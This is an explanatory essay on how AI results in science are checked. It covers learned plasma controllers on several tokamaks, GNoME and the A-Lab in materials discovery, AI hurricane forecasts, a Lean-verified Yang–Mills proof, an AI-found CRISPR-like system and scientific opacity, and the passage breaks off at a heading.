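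Finally, a run ended immediately, with a large negative reward, if the plasma entered a region that the simulator represents badly or if a coil exceeded its current limit. The network learned to avoid these situations, so it could not learn tricks that work only where the simulator is wrong. The team also used the reward to handle a fault in TCV's power supplies, which can get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. They penalised currents near zero, and the trained network raised the voltage as the current changed direction.

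Researchers use "zero-shot transfer" to mean moving a controller to the real machine without further training, even if not everything worked the first time. Brendan Tracey reported in slides he presented in 2023 for Degrave and colleagues that deployment "mostly just worked", but also that the team had to revise the reward to achieve stability and upgrade the simulator before training succeeded. Those revisions shaped the final controller, even though no data from the machine changed its weights directly.

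### One network, 19 coils

TCV's conventional controller forms the plasma and holds its position and current until a preset moment, the handover, which came 87 milliseconds into the basic test. From then on, the network commands all 19 coils, using the measurements and targets at each moment. It applies only the mean voltage for each coil, so the same inputs always give the same output. No other program estimates the plasma's shape during the experiment.

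A single network can combine coils in ways that separate control loops usually rule out. Conventional designs tend to reserve certain coils for driving the plasma current, whereas the trained network used varying mixtures of those and the shaping coils. Because it trained on the full equations instead of a linear model, it also accounts for cases where the plasma does not respond in proportion to the voltages.

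The actor lacks the integral term of a PID loop. Without memory, it can't add up past errors, so it can't detect that the elongation has been slightly too low for the last tenth of a second. Degrave and colleagues saw small constant errors of this kind. Giving the actor a memory might remove them, but it could also make the network depend more on the simulator's particular behaviour. Tracey and colleagues later used a simpler remedy, supplying the average past error in the plasma current as an extra input.

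The method relies on a great deal of established physics. The Grad–Shafranov equation dates from the 1950s, and the circuit laws are older. TCV's engineers knew the position and electrical properties of every coil. Past experiments supplied the ranges for the varied plasma parameters and the starting state of each simulated run. Felici, comparing the two approaches, summarizes this as "Domain knowledge is in simulator". The controller only had to learn which voltages to apply, given equations that physicists already trusted, whereas AlphaFold had no equation for the forces that fold a protein.

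A good run on TCV is therefore also evidence that the simulator is accurate. Degrave and colleagues conclude that equations of this type are accurate enough to train controllers that work on a real machine, and suggest using them to test control of tokamaks that nobody has built yet. The argument is weaker for goals that depend on physics FGE leaves out. Training a network to maximise fusion power, for example, would require a simulator that also predicts the temperature and density inside the plasma, and Felici expects this to need much more complex models.

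## What did the plasma experiments show, and has the method spread?

Degrave and colleagues first tested their network on TCV by taking a plasma through the phases of an ordinary experiment. After taking over control, the network steadied the plasma current at 110 kiloamperes (kA) and raised it to 150 kA. It increased the plasma's elongation (height divided by width) from 1.24 to 1.44, moved the plasma vertically by 10 centimetres and formed an X-point. Then it undid these changes and lowered the current to 70 kA for a safe shutdown.

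To score the shape, a program finds the distance d from each of the 32 target points to the nearest part of the plasma's edge, and repeats this throughout the test:

shape error = √( average of d² over all points and all moments )

Between 0.1 and 1.0 seconds, the shape error was 0.75 cm and the current error, calculated the same way, was 0.62 kA. Both were well within the team's targets of 2 cm and 5 kA. An average like this can hide a large error at one point, though. The shape error would also be 0.75 cm if 31 points were 0.5 cm from the edge and the remaining one was 3.2 cm away.

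The team then trained new networks for plasmas that are harder to hold or more useful to physicists:

| Plasma | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like shape, with heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The plasma with an elongation of 1.9 has a vertical instability that grows at 1.4 kHz. For the ITER-like shape, beams of fast neutral atoms heated the plasma until it entered H-mode, a state in which it keeps its heat better. This changed its pressure considerably while the network held the shape. A plasma with negative triangularity has a cross-section like a backwards D. It also keeps its heat well, but without the steep pressure drop at the edge that is typical of H-mode.

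A snowflake has two X-points close together, which spreads the escaping particles over more places on the wall. The network formed the X-points 34 cm apart, then brought them to within 6.6 cm of each other. The overall shape error was the smallest in the table, but the X-points were off by 3.7 cm on average, more than half their final separation.

In the most unusual test, the network held two plasmas, or droplets, one above the other for the planned 200 milliseconds while raising the current in each. Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably hold droplets too, but say engineers would first have to work out new coil currents, write programs to estimate the droplets' positions in real time and tune the gains. For reinforcement learning, the team changed the starting state in the simulator and wrote a new reward. Nobody tried the existing methods on droplets, so the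 saving in work is the researchers' estimate.

### How good is the yardstick?

In these tests, a reconstruction program called LIUQE estimates the plasma's edge by finding the plasma that obeys the Grad–Shafranov equation and best fits the magnetic measurements. Its results match camera images only to about 1 cm, so the shape error in the basic test is smaller than the uncertainty of the reconstruction used to measure it.

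If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25 cm in the basic test. For the plasma with an elongation of 1.9, they combine to √(1.6² + 1²) = 1.9 cm, just under the 2 cm that the team considered reasonable. If both errors point the same way, they add up to 1.75 cm and 2.6 cm. The basic test stays under 2 cm in either case, but the more elongated plasma may not.

The network's errors and LIUQE's may not be independent, because both use the same magnetic sensors. A badly calibrated sensor could cause the network to put the plasma in the wrong place and LIUQE to report that it is in the right place. LIUQE and the training simulator also both assume the Grad–Shafranov equation. The errors in plasma current are calculated from the LIUQE reconstruction too.

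Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the reconstruction. Cameras look into the vessel, and the network never receives their images. One image from the basic test shows the plasma with legs extending from an X-point to the wall, and another shows two distinct droplets. The images confirm the kind of shape, but not its position to the millimetre. The plasma's survival is stronger evidence of control. Without correction, a plasma with a 1.4 kHz instability would hit the wall within a few milliseconds, so the network must have been making roughly the right corrections throughout.

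Degrave and colleagues repeated only a little of this. They ran the controller for the ITER-like shape once without heating, and it performed much as it did in the heated run before the heating started. They report no run of TCV's conventional controller on the same targets. The experiments therefore show that one network can handle all of the magnetic control, but not that it is more accurate than the system it replaced.

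### What the team tried to fix

Tracey and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that drawbacks had limited the method's uptake, and worked on three of them: limited accuracy, small persistent errors and long training times.

To improve accuracy, they made the reward stricter, so that only a perfect match of the plasma's edge earned full marks and an error of 2.5 cm, instead of 5 cm, earned almost none. In simulations of a simple plasma that had only to stay as it was, this cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. They then tested three networks on TCV, with one run each:

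| Network | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Older controller | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software, original reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training software, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but raised it on TCV, from 0.70 to 0.86 cm. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance that day was near the limit of the range used in training. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty of the reconstruction, and with one run each it could be chance. The gap between simulation and machine is much clearer, since the error of the network with the stricter reward was almost five times as large on TCV as in the simulator.

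The improvement was larger for the snowflake, where a network trained first on the ordinary reward and then on a stricter one for the X-points reduced their error on TCV from 3.66 to 1.74 cm. Tracey and colleagues describe this as a 59.7% reduction, but the two numbers give 52%. However, 0.58 seconds after the handover, the plasma began to swing up and down and the network lost control. The experiment ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine. The 1.74 cm covers only the period before this happened.

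Adding the average past error in the plasma current as an input, to correct persistent errors, greatly reduced the bias in three simulated training runs. It also made shape errors slightly larger, and the paper includes no test of this change on TCV.

Training on the basic test had stalled for days because the network had to learn to form an X-point, and it could practise this only after simulating everything that came before. Tracey and colleagues split the test into three parts and started some copies of the simulator in the middle. This cut training from 40 hours to about 10, and the resulting network worked on TCV without any visible side effects.

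A trained network works well only near the target shape it was trained on. In simulation, the network for the basic test scored 98.5 out of 100. When the researchers moved its target shape down by 2 cm without further training, it scored 97.3. At 10 cm it scored 84.7, and at 20 cm only 33.5. Continuing to train the old network on the shifted target helped for the smallest shift but slowed learning for the largest. Tracey and colleagues conclude that raising simulated scores further will bring little improvement unless the simulator also matches the real machine more closely.

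### Avoiding an instability that physics cannot predict in time

These experiments all concern the plasma's outline and current. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) addressed a problem inside the plasma. They worked at DIII-D in San Diego, the largest tokamak in the United States. Magnetic field lines in a tokamak lie on nested surfaces. In a tearing instability, some of the lines break and reconnect into separate "islands", the plasma loses energy, and a disruption often follows. High pressure helps fusion but tends to trigger the instability.

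Simulating tearing from physical laws takes too long to guide an experiment while it runs, so Seo and colleagues trained a neural network on past DIII-D experiments, which they had labelled as stable or tearing. From measured profiles of the plasma and the planned settings of the machine, it predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds ahead, and a number T between 0 and 1 for how likely tearing is. This network then served as the simulator in which a second network, the controller, learned by reinforcement learning. The reward was

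- β_N, a normalised measure of pressure, if T is below a threshold k
- k − T, which is never positive, otherwise

With the threshold k set at 0.5, a β_N of 2.0 at a predicted risk T of 0.4 gives a reward of 2.0, while a β_N of 2.3 at T = 0.6 gives −0.1. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure until the predicted risk nears the threshold.

The controller set targets only for the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity of the upper part of the plasma. DIII-D's conventional control system then calculated the coil currents and the power of each beam needed to meet these targets. On TCV, by contrast, the network replaced the conventional controllers.

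In one comparison shot (a single run of a tokamak), conventional feedback held β_N at 2.3, tearing began at 2.6 seconds, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. In another, with β_N at a safer 1.7, the plasma stayed stable. With the learned controller and k = 0.5, the plasma lasted until the planned end and reached a higher pressure, summed over the shot, than in the 1.7 shot.

Seo and colleagues describe three more shots under the learned controller. With k = 0.7 the plasma also lasted, at a higher estimated risk. With k = 0.2 it ended in a disruption. The controller tried to cut the beam power when the danger appeared, but the power was already at the minimum that the operators had set to keep the plasma in H-mode. The training had not included this limit. In the remaining shot, control of the plasma current failed for reasons unrelated to the network, and the plasma later disrupted.

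The wider comparison is weaker evidence for the learned controller than it first appears. Before the controller took part, every shot of the session except the cautious one disrupted, and afterwards only two did. But the earlier group includes shots in which tearing began before the network had taken over. Leaving these out of the network's record is reasonable, since it had no chance to act, but it also removes the plasmas that failed soonest. The order of the shots was also not random, and the conventional shots held a fixed pressure. A conventional controller that also reduced the power at a warning would have been a stronger baseline. An earlier DIII-D experiment had used a simple rule of that kind, though under conditions in which tearing is less likely.

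The graphs showing that T stayed below the threshold are weaker evidence than they appear, because T comes from the same model used to train the controller. The stronger evidence is that measurements showed no large tearing instability in the two successful shots. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept that needs more experiments.

### Experiments on other machines

Learned magnetic control has also been used on the DIII-D tokamak. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, a team led by the company Next Step Fusion, trained a network to turn magnetic sensor readings directly into commands for 18 coils, 4,000 times a second. In one shot, the network controlled the plasma for longer than it had in training, and the plasma stayed steady after the operators switched off the separate fast loop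 for vertical position. But the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall than planned, because the heating was stronger than in training and raised the pressure.

The team then changed how the training treated pressure. Later controllers no longer reacted visibly to changes in heating. Across 11 shots, the plasma's edge was in most cases less than 1.2 cm from its target on average, and the height of the X-point was off by about 4 cm. These figures come from the last 100 milliseconds of each controller's turn, so they leave out the disturbance just after the handover. Each network works with only one wiring of DIII-D's coils, and operators usually change the wiring when they need a different shape.

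*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for HL-3, a tokamak in Chengdu, that was trained without a physics simulator. The researchers trained a network on records of past shots to predict how the plasma's current and shape respond to the coils, and the controller learned by interacting with this network. It then ran 17 coils on the real machine for 400 milliseconds. The controller's training took 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so similar training could fit between shots on ITER, which may be as little as half an hour apart.

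A model trained on records of past shots learns only from conditions that have already occurred. Wu and colleagues trained their model on shots with currents of 300 to 600 kA, and its prediction for a 700 kA shot was off by 153 kA. Adding a handful of 700 kA shots to the training data cut the error by about 90%. A physics simulator such as FGE doesn't need such examples, because its equations also hold at untried currents.

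The closest thing to a matched comparison with a conventional controller comes from EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak (one with an unusually narrow central hole) operated by the Chinese company ENN. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the main cause of disruptions on the machine. Of 251 recent shots, 38% had disrupted, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of these disruptions.

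In seven shots, the machine's usual PID controller held the plasma for 100 milliseconds and the learned one for the next 100. Both typically kept it within 1 to 5 millimetres of the target height. The learned controller used less voltage in all seven shots. If each controller were equally likely to use less voltage, this would happen by chance only once in 128 times. But the PID controller always went first, so the learned one may have used less voltage each time because the plasma was already calmer.

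In the same team's simulator, however, the learned controller accumulated about twice the tracking error of the PID controller on a moving target. It beat the PID controller only after the researchers gave it the sum of past errors, the same kind of information that the TCV network had lacked. The learned controller also performed worse on the real machine when the plasma current began to fall at the end of one shot, and the plasma drifted and swung more widely.

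A second team, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), tested a broader controller on EXL-50U. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, a network regulated the plasma's current and position for up to 650 milliseconds. The team used a PID controller for the fast coils that stop vertical motion because the network could not compute its output fast enough.

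In November 2026 a team at DIII-D extended control further into the plasma's interior. Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, trained controllers on a model built from about 16,000 past shots to steer the plasma's rotation speed and electron temperature at each distance from the centre. Each controller was tested in one shot. The rotation was off by about 20% of its average target. The electron temperature was off by about 52%, because the plasma was already heating up quickly when the network took over and stayed too hot. Sonker and colleagues had no machine time to test a rival controller, and they call the two shots demonstrations.

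### Simulated reactors, and SPARC

Plasma control for ITER and other large tokamaks still under construction can only be studied in simulation. Choi and colleagues trained a controller to keep the stored energy and safety factor (a measure of how tightly the field lines wind) of an ITER-sized plasma at their targets by adjusting the plasma current, heating beams and elongation every half second. When the researchers added a false offset to the energy reading, the controller adjusted its commands in response, which shows that it had not just memorised a setting for each target. The simulator leaves out the behaviour of the coils and the lower-level controllers that would have to carry out the commands, so the study did not test whether they could do so.

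Google DeepMind, which developed the same simulator, TORAX, announced a partnership in October 2025 with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building the SPARC tokamak in Massachusetts. The partners planned to use TORAX to simulate SPARC's plasmas and to explore learned control of them. SPARC was still under construction at the time, so they could not yet test a controller there. DeepMind's published evidence of control on a real machine still comes from TCV.

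### Is learned control in routine use?

Learned controllers have run on at least four tokamaks: TCV, DIII-D, HL-3 and EXL-50U. In these experiments, the conventional system created the plasma, and the network took over for a limited period. Subbotin and colleagues tested theirs at the end of shots to avoid disturbing other research. On EXL-50U, control returned to the conventional system after each test.

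Xing and colleagues' review found that PID, or a version of it without the integral term, is still the standard method for controlling vertical position on most tokamaks. Their list includes TCV and DIII-D, the two machines with the best-known learned controllers. No machine in their comparison relies on a learned controller for everyday operation.

Part of the reason is that a network may need new training for each shape or coil wiring, and researchers have to compete for the machine time to test it. Safety is another reason. Degrave and colleagues note that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid a disruption, and they recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic protection system on any tokamak that could not withstand one.

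## What happens where the check is weaker, slower or of another kind?

AlphaFold and the plasma controller were both introduced in fields that already had good ways to catch mistakes. Structural biologists had CASP's blind test, and an unstable plasma hits the wall within milliseconds if its controller fails. Elsewhere, scientists may have only another calculation to compare an AI result with, or may wait years for an experiment. Four recent cases differ in what people check, what they check it against, who does the checking, how soon and at what cost.

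### New materials

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a system called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. That was more than 45 times the number of such substances in the history of science, according to the Financial Times' *Google DeepMind researchers use AI tool to find 2mn new materials*. The claim was that the crystals were stable, which means that no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy:

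margin = E(compound) − E(best rival mixture)

Suppose a compound ABO₃ has an energy of −2.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Its atoms could also form a mixture of AO, at −2.30 eV per atom, and BO₂, at −2.60. The mixture has two atoms in AO for every three in BO₂, so its average energy is (2 × −2.30 + 3 × −2.60) / 5 = −2.48 eV per atom. ABO₃ is 0.02 eV per atom lower than the mixture, so it counts as stable. If someone later finds a rival mixture at −2.51, ABO₃ will no longer count as stable.

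In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues describe GNoME, a network they trained to estimate this energy from the arrangement of the atoms. They checked the promising candidates with density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation, and added the results to the training data for the next round. By the end, more than 80% of the structures the network picked passed the calculation. Many candidates proved unstable relative to other candidates, which left about 380,000 as stable. GNoME also found crystals with five or six elements after training on crystals with at most four (Axios, *An AI boost for developing new materials*, 2023), so it was not simply copying.

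But this check compared one calculation with another. The calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and gives every atom a fixed place, whereas in a furnace two similar metals may share sites at random. Random mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 for each site that two elements share equally (k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature). At 1,000 kelvin that is 0.000086 × 1,000 × 0.69, or about 0.06 eV per site. If the ordered arrangement's calculated energy is lower by less than this, the disordered version will probably form instead, and chemists may have known that version for decades.

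The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Thousands of entries contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. The chemists also objected to the word "materials", since nobody had shown that the compounds had a useful function. DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by the paper and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted structures; Merchant and colleagues had counted 736. Those structures show that GNoME can find real compounds, but not what share of the remaining hundreds of thousands are real.

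The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make predicted compounds. Its robots mixed and heated powders, then passed X-rays through the product. Software compared the resulting pattern of peaks with the one calculated for the target. In 2023 the team reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days of work.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. They judged the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable, and thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Bragg's law shows how a crystallographer can tell the difference:

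λ = 2d · sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the spacing between layers of atoms, and the beam is deflected by 2θ. With the usual wavelength of 1.54 Å, layers 4 Å apart give a peak at 22°. Ordering can double the crystal's repeat distance to 8 Å, which adds a peak at 11°. If that peak is missing, the powder probably contains the disordered version. But such peaks are often weak, so a program that scores the overall fit may give a good score even when they are missing.

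Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied at the time that a person could analyse the patterns better, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots had needed 17 days, but the team's formal correction took more than two years and came in 2026. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the team upheld its conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and marked the other four as inconclusive. The amended count is 36 compounds from 57 targets (one target seems to have dropped out), a success rate of 63% instead of 71%. The team also narrowed "new" to mean new to the platform that made the predictions. It therefore gave up much of its claim to novelty but little of its claim about what the robots had made.

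The problem of novelty has since come up again. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reports that MatterGen, Microsoft's generator of crystal structures, predicted compounds that were already in its training data. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI cannot succeed without chemical insight, because data on materials are too scarce and synthesis is too complicated.

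A robotic laboratory can get a much better check if its question is easier to answer. Rainbow, another automated system, made 3,648 batches of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that emit light, while searching for recipes that gave bright, pure light at six chosen colours. It then scaled up production thirtyfold. An instrument can measure brightness and colour straight away, and nobody has to decide whether the crystal is new to science. Rainbow's result is therefore closer to the plasma controller's than to GNoME's, although GNoME is also materials research.

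### Hurricane forecasts

Every hurricane forecast is a blind test, because the outcome does not exist yet. No model can have trained on it, and it does not need to be kept secret, as laboratories do with protein structures for CASP.

Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on records of the atmosphere and of several thousand past storms. The model predicts the path of a storm and the strength of its winds. The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic, has used AI models since June 2025. It publishes a new forecast every six hours, and after the storm it compares each one with its best estimate of what happened. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre, and a model's advantage over the official forecast is

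improvement = (official error − model error) / official error

In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model beat the official forecasts of storms' paths by up to 30% at five days and matched them on strength, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (September 2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. A 30% improvement would, for example, cut an error of 300 km to 210 km. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and that the center ranks it among its best tools.

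The five-day figure is less certain than one would expect from the number of forecasts. A storm that lasts exactly seven days gives 25 one-day forecasts but only nine five-day ones, and all nine concern the same storm in much the same weather. By early September the Atlantic season is usually less than half over, so a few storms may account for most of the difference. The official forecasters could consult the model but still predicted storm paths less accurately than it did, which suggests that they may not have relied on it enough.

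The center's record of a storm is itself an estimate. The storm's position is fairly easy to determine from satellite images. Wind speed is harder, especially when no aircraft flies into the storm, so scores for forecasts of strength are less exact than scores for forecasts of the path.

Still, few AI systems are tested so often with so little extra work, since forecasters have to track every storm anyway. If the model got worse, the center would probably notice within a season. But a season of good averages doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be accurate, and a storm unlike any in the training records could expose a weakness that ordinary storms do not.

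### A proof that a computer has checked

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In 1954 the physicists Yang and Mills wrote down a type of theory that later turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists calculate with it using well-tested approximations. "Existence" here means that the full theory, without the approximations, can satisfy a consistent set of axioms, which 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains nobody had shown. Proving existence is the first part of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The second part, called the mass gap, asks for a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

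OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows logically from the axioms and earlier results. The written version runs to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026). A human referee could easily overlook a gap in a text that long, whereas the kernel rejects a proof with a single missing step. Earlier the same month, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

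Lean can't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one that people care about. Xena, a mathematicians' blog about Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This statement is false when written with Lean's standard counting numbers, because they include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but a proof of it would fail, which would reveal the mistake.

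A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can be true and have a valid proof. If the same person mistakenly wrote "n = 3" where the theorem has "n is 3 or more", Lean would accept a correct proof of a case that mathematicians settled centuries ago. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper.

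Reading a theorem's formal statement can be a large job. One recent Lean proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its main theorem means, and the Xena blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones. The check can also be hard to run. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the same author could compile it only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean's kernel may also contain errors, and its developers had to deal with one in 2026.

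For Yang–Mills, the main difficulty was stating what to prove. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the prize problem, requires the theory to satisfy axioms that physicists and mathematicians already accept. But a theory of particles that never interact can satisfy such axioms too, so a useful theorem must also show that the theory is Yang–Mills theory.

OpenAI approached David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on theories of this kind, and he assembled a committee of five, including Jaffe and Michael Douglas, who has followed the problem for twenty years. In early November they were comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). On 25 November the committee reported that the theorem OpenAI first offered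 as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction rests on. No proof checker can detect this, because whether a step is valid doesn't depend on who thought of it first. 4 gravitons regards the approach to Gross as an attempt to win the approval of a pillar of theoretical physics. That is plausible, but the committee's public criticism suggests that it didn't simply approve what it was given.

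The review also delayed publication. Mathematicians complained that they could not see a proof that OpenAI had announced, and the Lean version came out only on 10 November, two weeks later, as Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. Douglas and colleagues still see value in a short, fixed delay before release, but think physicists should discuss such a policy openly first. Until they do, the committee will not hold anything back. On 25 November it released the rest of OpenAI's material, with each item marked as unassessed. OpenAI seems to accept that more work is needed after a proof is produced, since it calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

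### An enzyme system whose function nobody knew

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its AI model Claude, working as agents, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. CRISPR is a defence that many bacteria use against viruses. The bacterium stores short pieces of viral DNA between copies of a repeated sequence, and its enzymes use those pieces to recognise and cut the same virus later. Biologists have turned one such system into a tool for editing genes, so they are interested in finding similar ones.

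Anyone with access to the databases can check that a pattern in the DNA exists. In ordinary CRISPR systems, each repeat is about 30 letters long. DNA has four letters, so the chance that two random stretches of 30 match is 1 in 4³⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸. Several copies in a row therefore didn't arise by chance. But the pattern doesn't show what the enzymes do. To learn that, somebody has to produce the enzymes, mix them with DNA or put them into cells, and see what changes. In early October the system's function was still unknown, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). The agents had by then supplied a hypothesis about where to look, much as AlphaFold's structure of Tmem81 did for fertilisation in zebrafish.

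Whether Claude found the system independently is a separate dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, as The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*.

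Experiments on the enzymes can't show whether the AI led the discovery, because the enzymes would work the same way whoever found them first. The useful evidence would be dated records: the Copenhagen team's notes and conversations, the instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents, and the contents of Claude's training data. Anthropic holds most of these, so outsiders would need its help to check the claim, though they can test the biology without it.

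### The cases side by side

A hurricane forecast is automatically tested by what the storm does, and a plasma controller is tested whenever it runs. A prediction about a protein, crystal or enzyme is tested only if somebody decides the experiment is worth doing. The table has one row for AlphaFold as a method and another for a single predicted structure.

| Case | What people check | Against what | Who checks | How soon | Cost |
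|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, the method | Accuracy across many proteins | Unreleased experimental structures | CASP's independent assessors | Every two years | Low, because laboratories solve the structures anyway |
| AlphaFold, one structure | Positions of the atoms | An experiment on that protein | Any structural biologist | Often years later, usually never | Months or years of laboratory work |
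| Plasma controller | Shape, current and survival of the plasma | Magnetic measurements and cameras | The team running the tokamak | Milliseconds for a loss of control | Scarce machine time |
| GNoME | Stability of a crystal | Calculated energies of rival compounds | DeepMind, then outside chemists | During the search; synthesis may never follow | Computing, then laboratory work for each compound |
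| A-Lab | Identity and novelty of a powder | X-ray patterns and known compounds | Its own software, then outside chemists | Days for the software, over two years for the correction | Low for each sample, high in experts' time |
| Hurricane model | A storm's path and strength | The storm itself | The National Hurricane Center | Within days | Very low, because forecasters track the storm anyway |
| Yang–Mills proof | Validity, then meaning and credit | Rules of logic, then accepted definitions and earlier work | Lean, then a committee of five | About a month for the committee | Computing and experts' time |
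| CRISPR-like system | Existence of the pattern, function and priority | DNA databases, experiments and dated records | Anyone, then laboratories; Anthropic holds many of the records | Quickly for the pattern; function still open in early October | Low for the pattern, high for the function |

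## Does it matter that nobody can follow the network's reasoning?

A proof checker verifies a theorem by checking every step from the axioms to the conclusion. Nobody can check a predicted protein structure or a set of coil voltages this way. Anyone with the network's weights can read the steps of its computation, but these are multiplications and additions, and no single one is a reason to think that an atom belongs where AlphaFold put it.

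### What opacity is

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of opacity in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that matters for accepting its result. It is essentially opaque if the person, being human, could never know all of this. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that people may lack this knowledge because they have no access to the steps, or because they have access but too little time to check them all. A short program that prints a greeting is not opaque to someone who understands the processor, because that person can justify each step.

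AlphaFold does far too much calculation for a person to check by hand. For a protein of 300 residues, each triangle multiplicative update goes through 27 million combinations of three residues. The network makes two such updates in each of 48 blocks and runs up to four times, for a total of up to about 10 billion combinations. Someone checking one per second without a break would need about 330 years to check 10 billion, for this part of the calculation alone.

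The plasma controller is much smaller, with 266,280 parameters. One decision takes roughly that many multiplications, which a person could work through in about three days. They would then know that the voltages follow from the measurements and the weights, but not why those voltages suit that plasma.

Kathleen Creel's 2020 account of transparency covers this second kind of ignorance. As Duede (2022) describes it in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Creel calls a program algorithmically transparent if people can establish the general rules that turn its inputs into outputs, and structurally transparent if they can see how the program carries out those rules. Someone who fits a straight line to data can tell what each number means, such as how much a crop grows for each extra millimetre of rain. Training a deep network produces rules that nobody wrote, so people know neither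 the rules nor how the weights carry them out. Researchers can reduce this ignorance, as they did by examining AlphaFold's intermediate structures, but they cannot yet explain why a network produces a particular output.

### The worry as an argument

Put as an argument, the worry about opacity runs:

- Scientists may accept a result as a finding only if somebody can evaluate the reasons that support it.
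- If they accept an output because a network produced it, the reasons that support it are the steps inside the network.
- Nobody can evaluate those steps.
- Therefore, scientists may not accept an output as a finding because a network produced it.

Anyone who wants to keep using opaque networks in science has to reject one of these premises or show that the conclusion is less damaging than it seems. Peters (2024) objects in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists' minds are opaque too, so requiring that we can follow every internal step would also rule out human science.

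### Duede's reply

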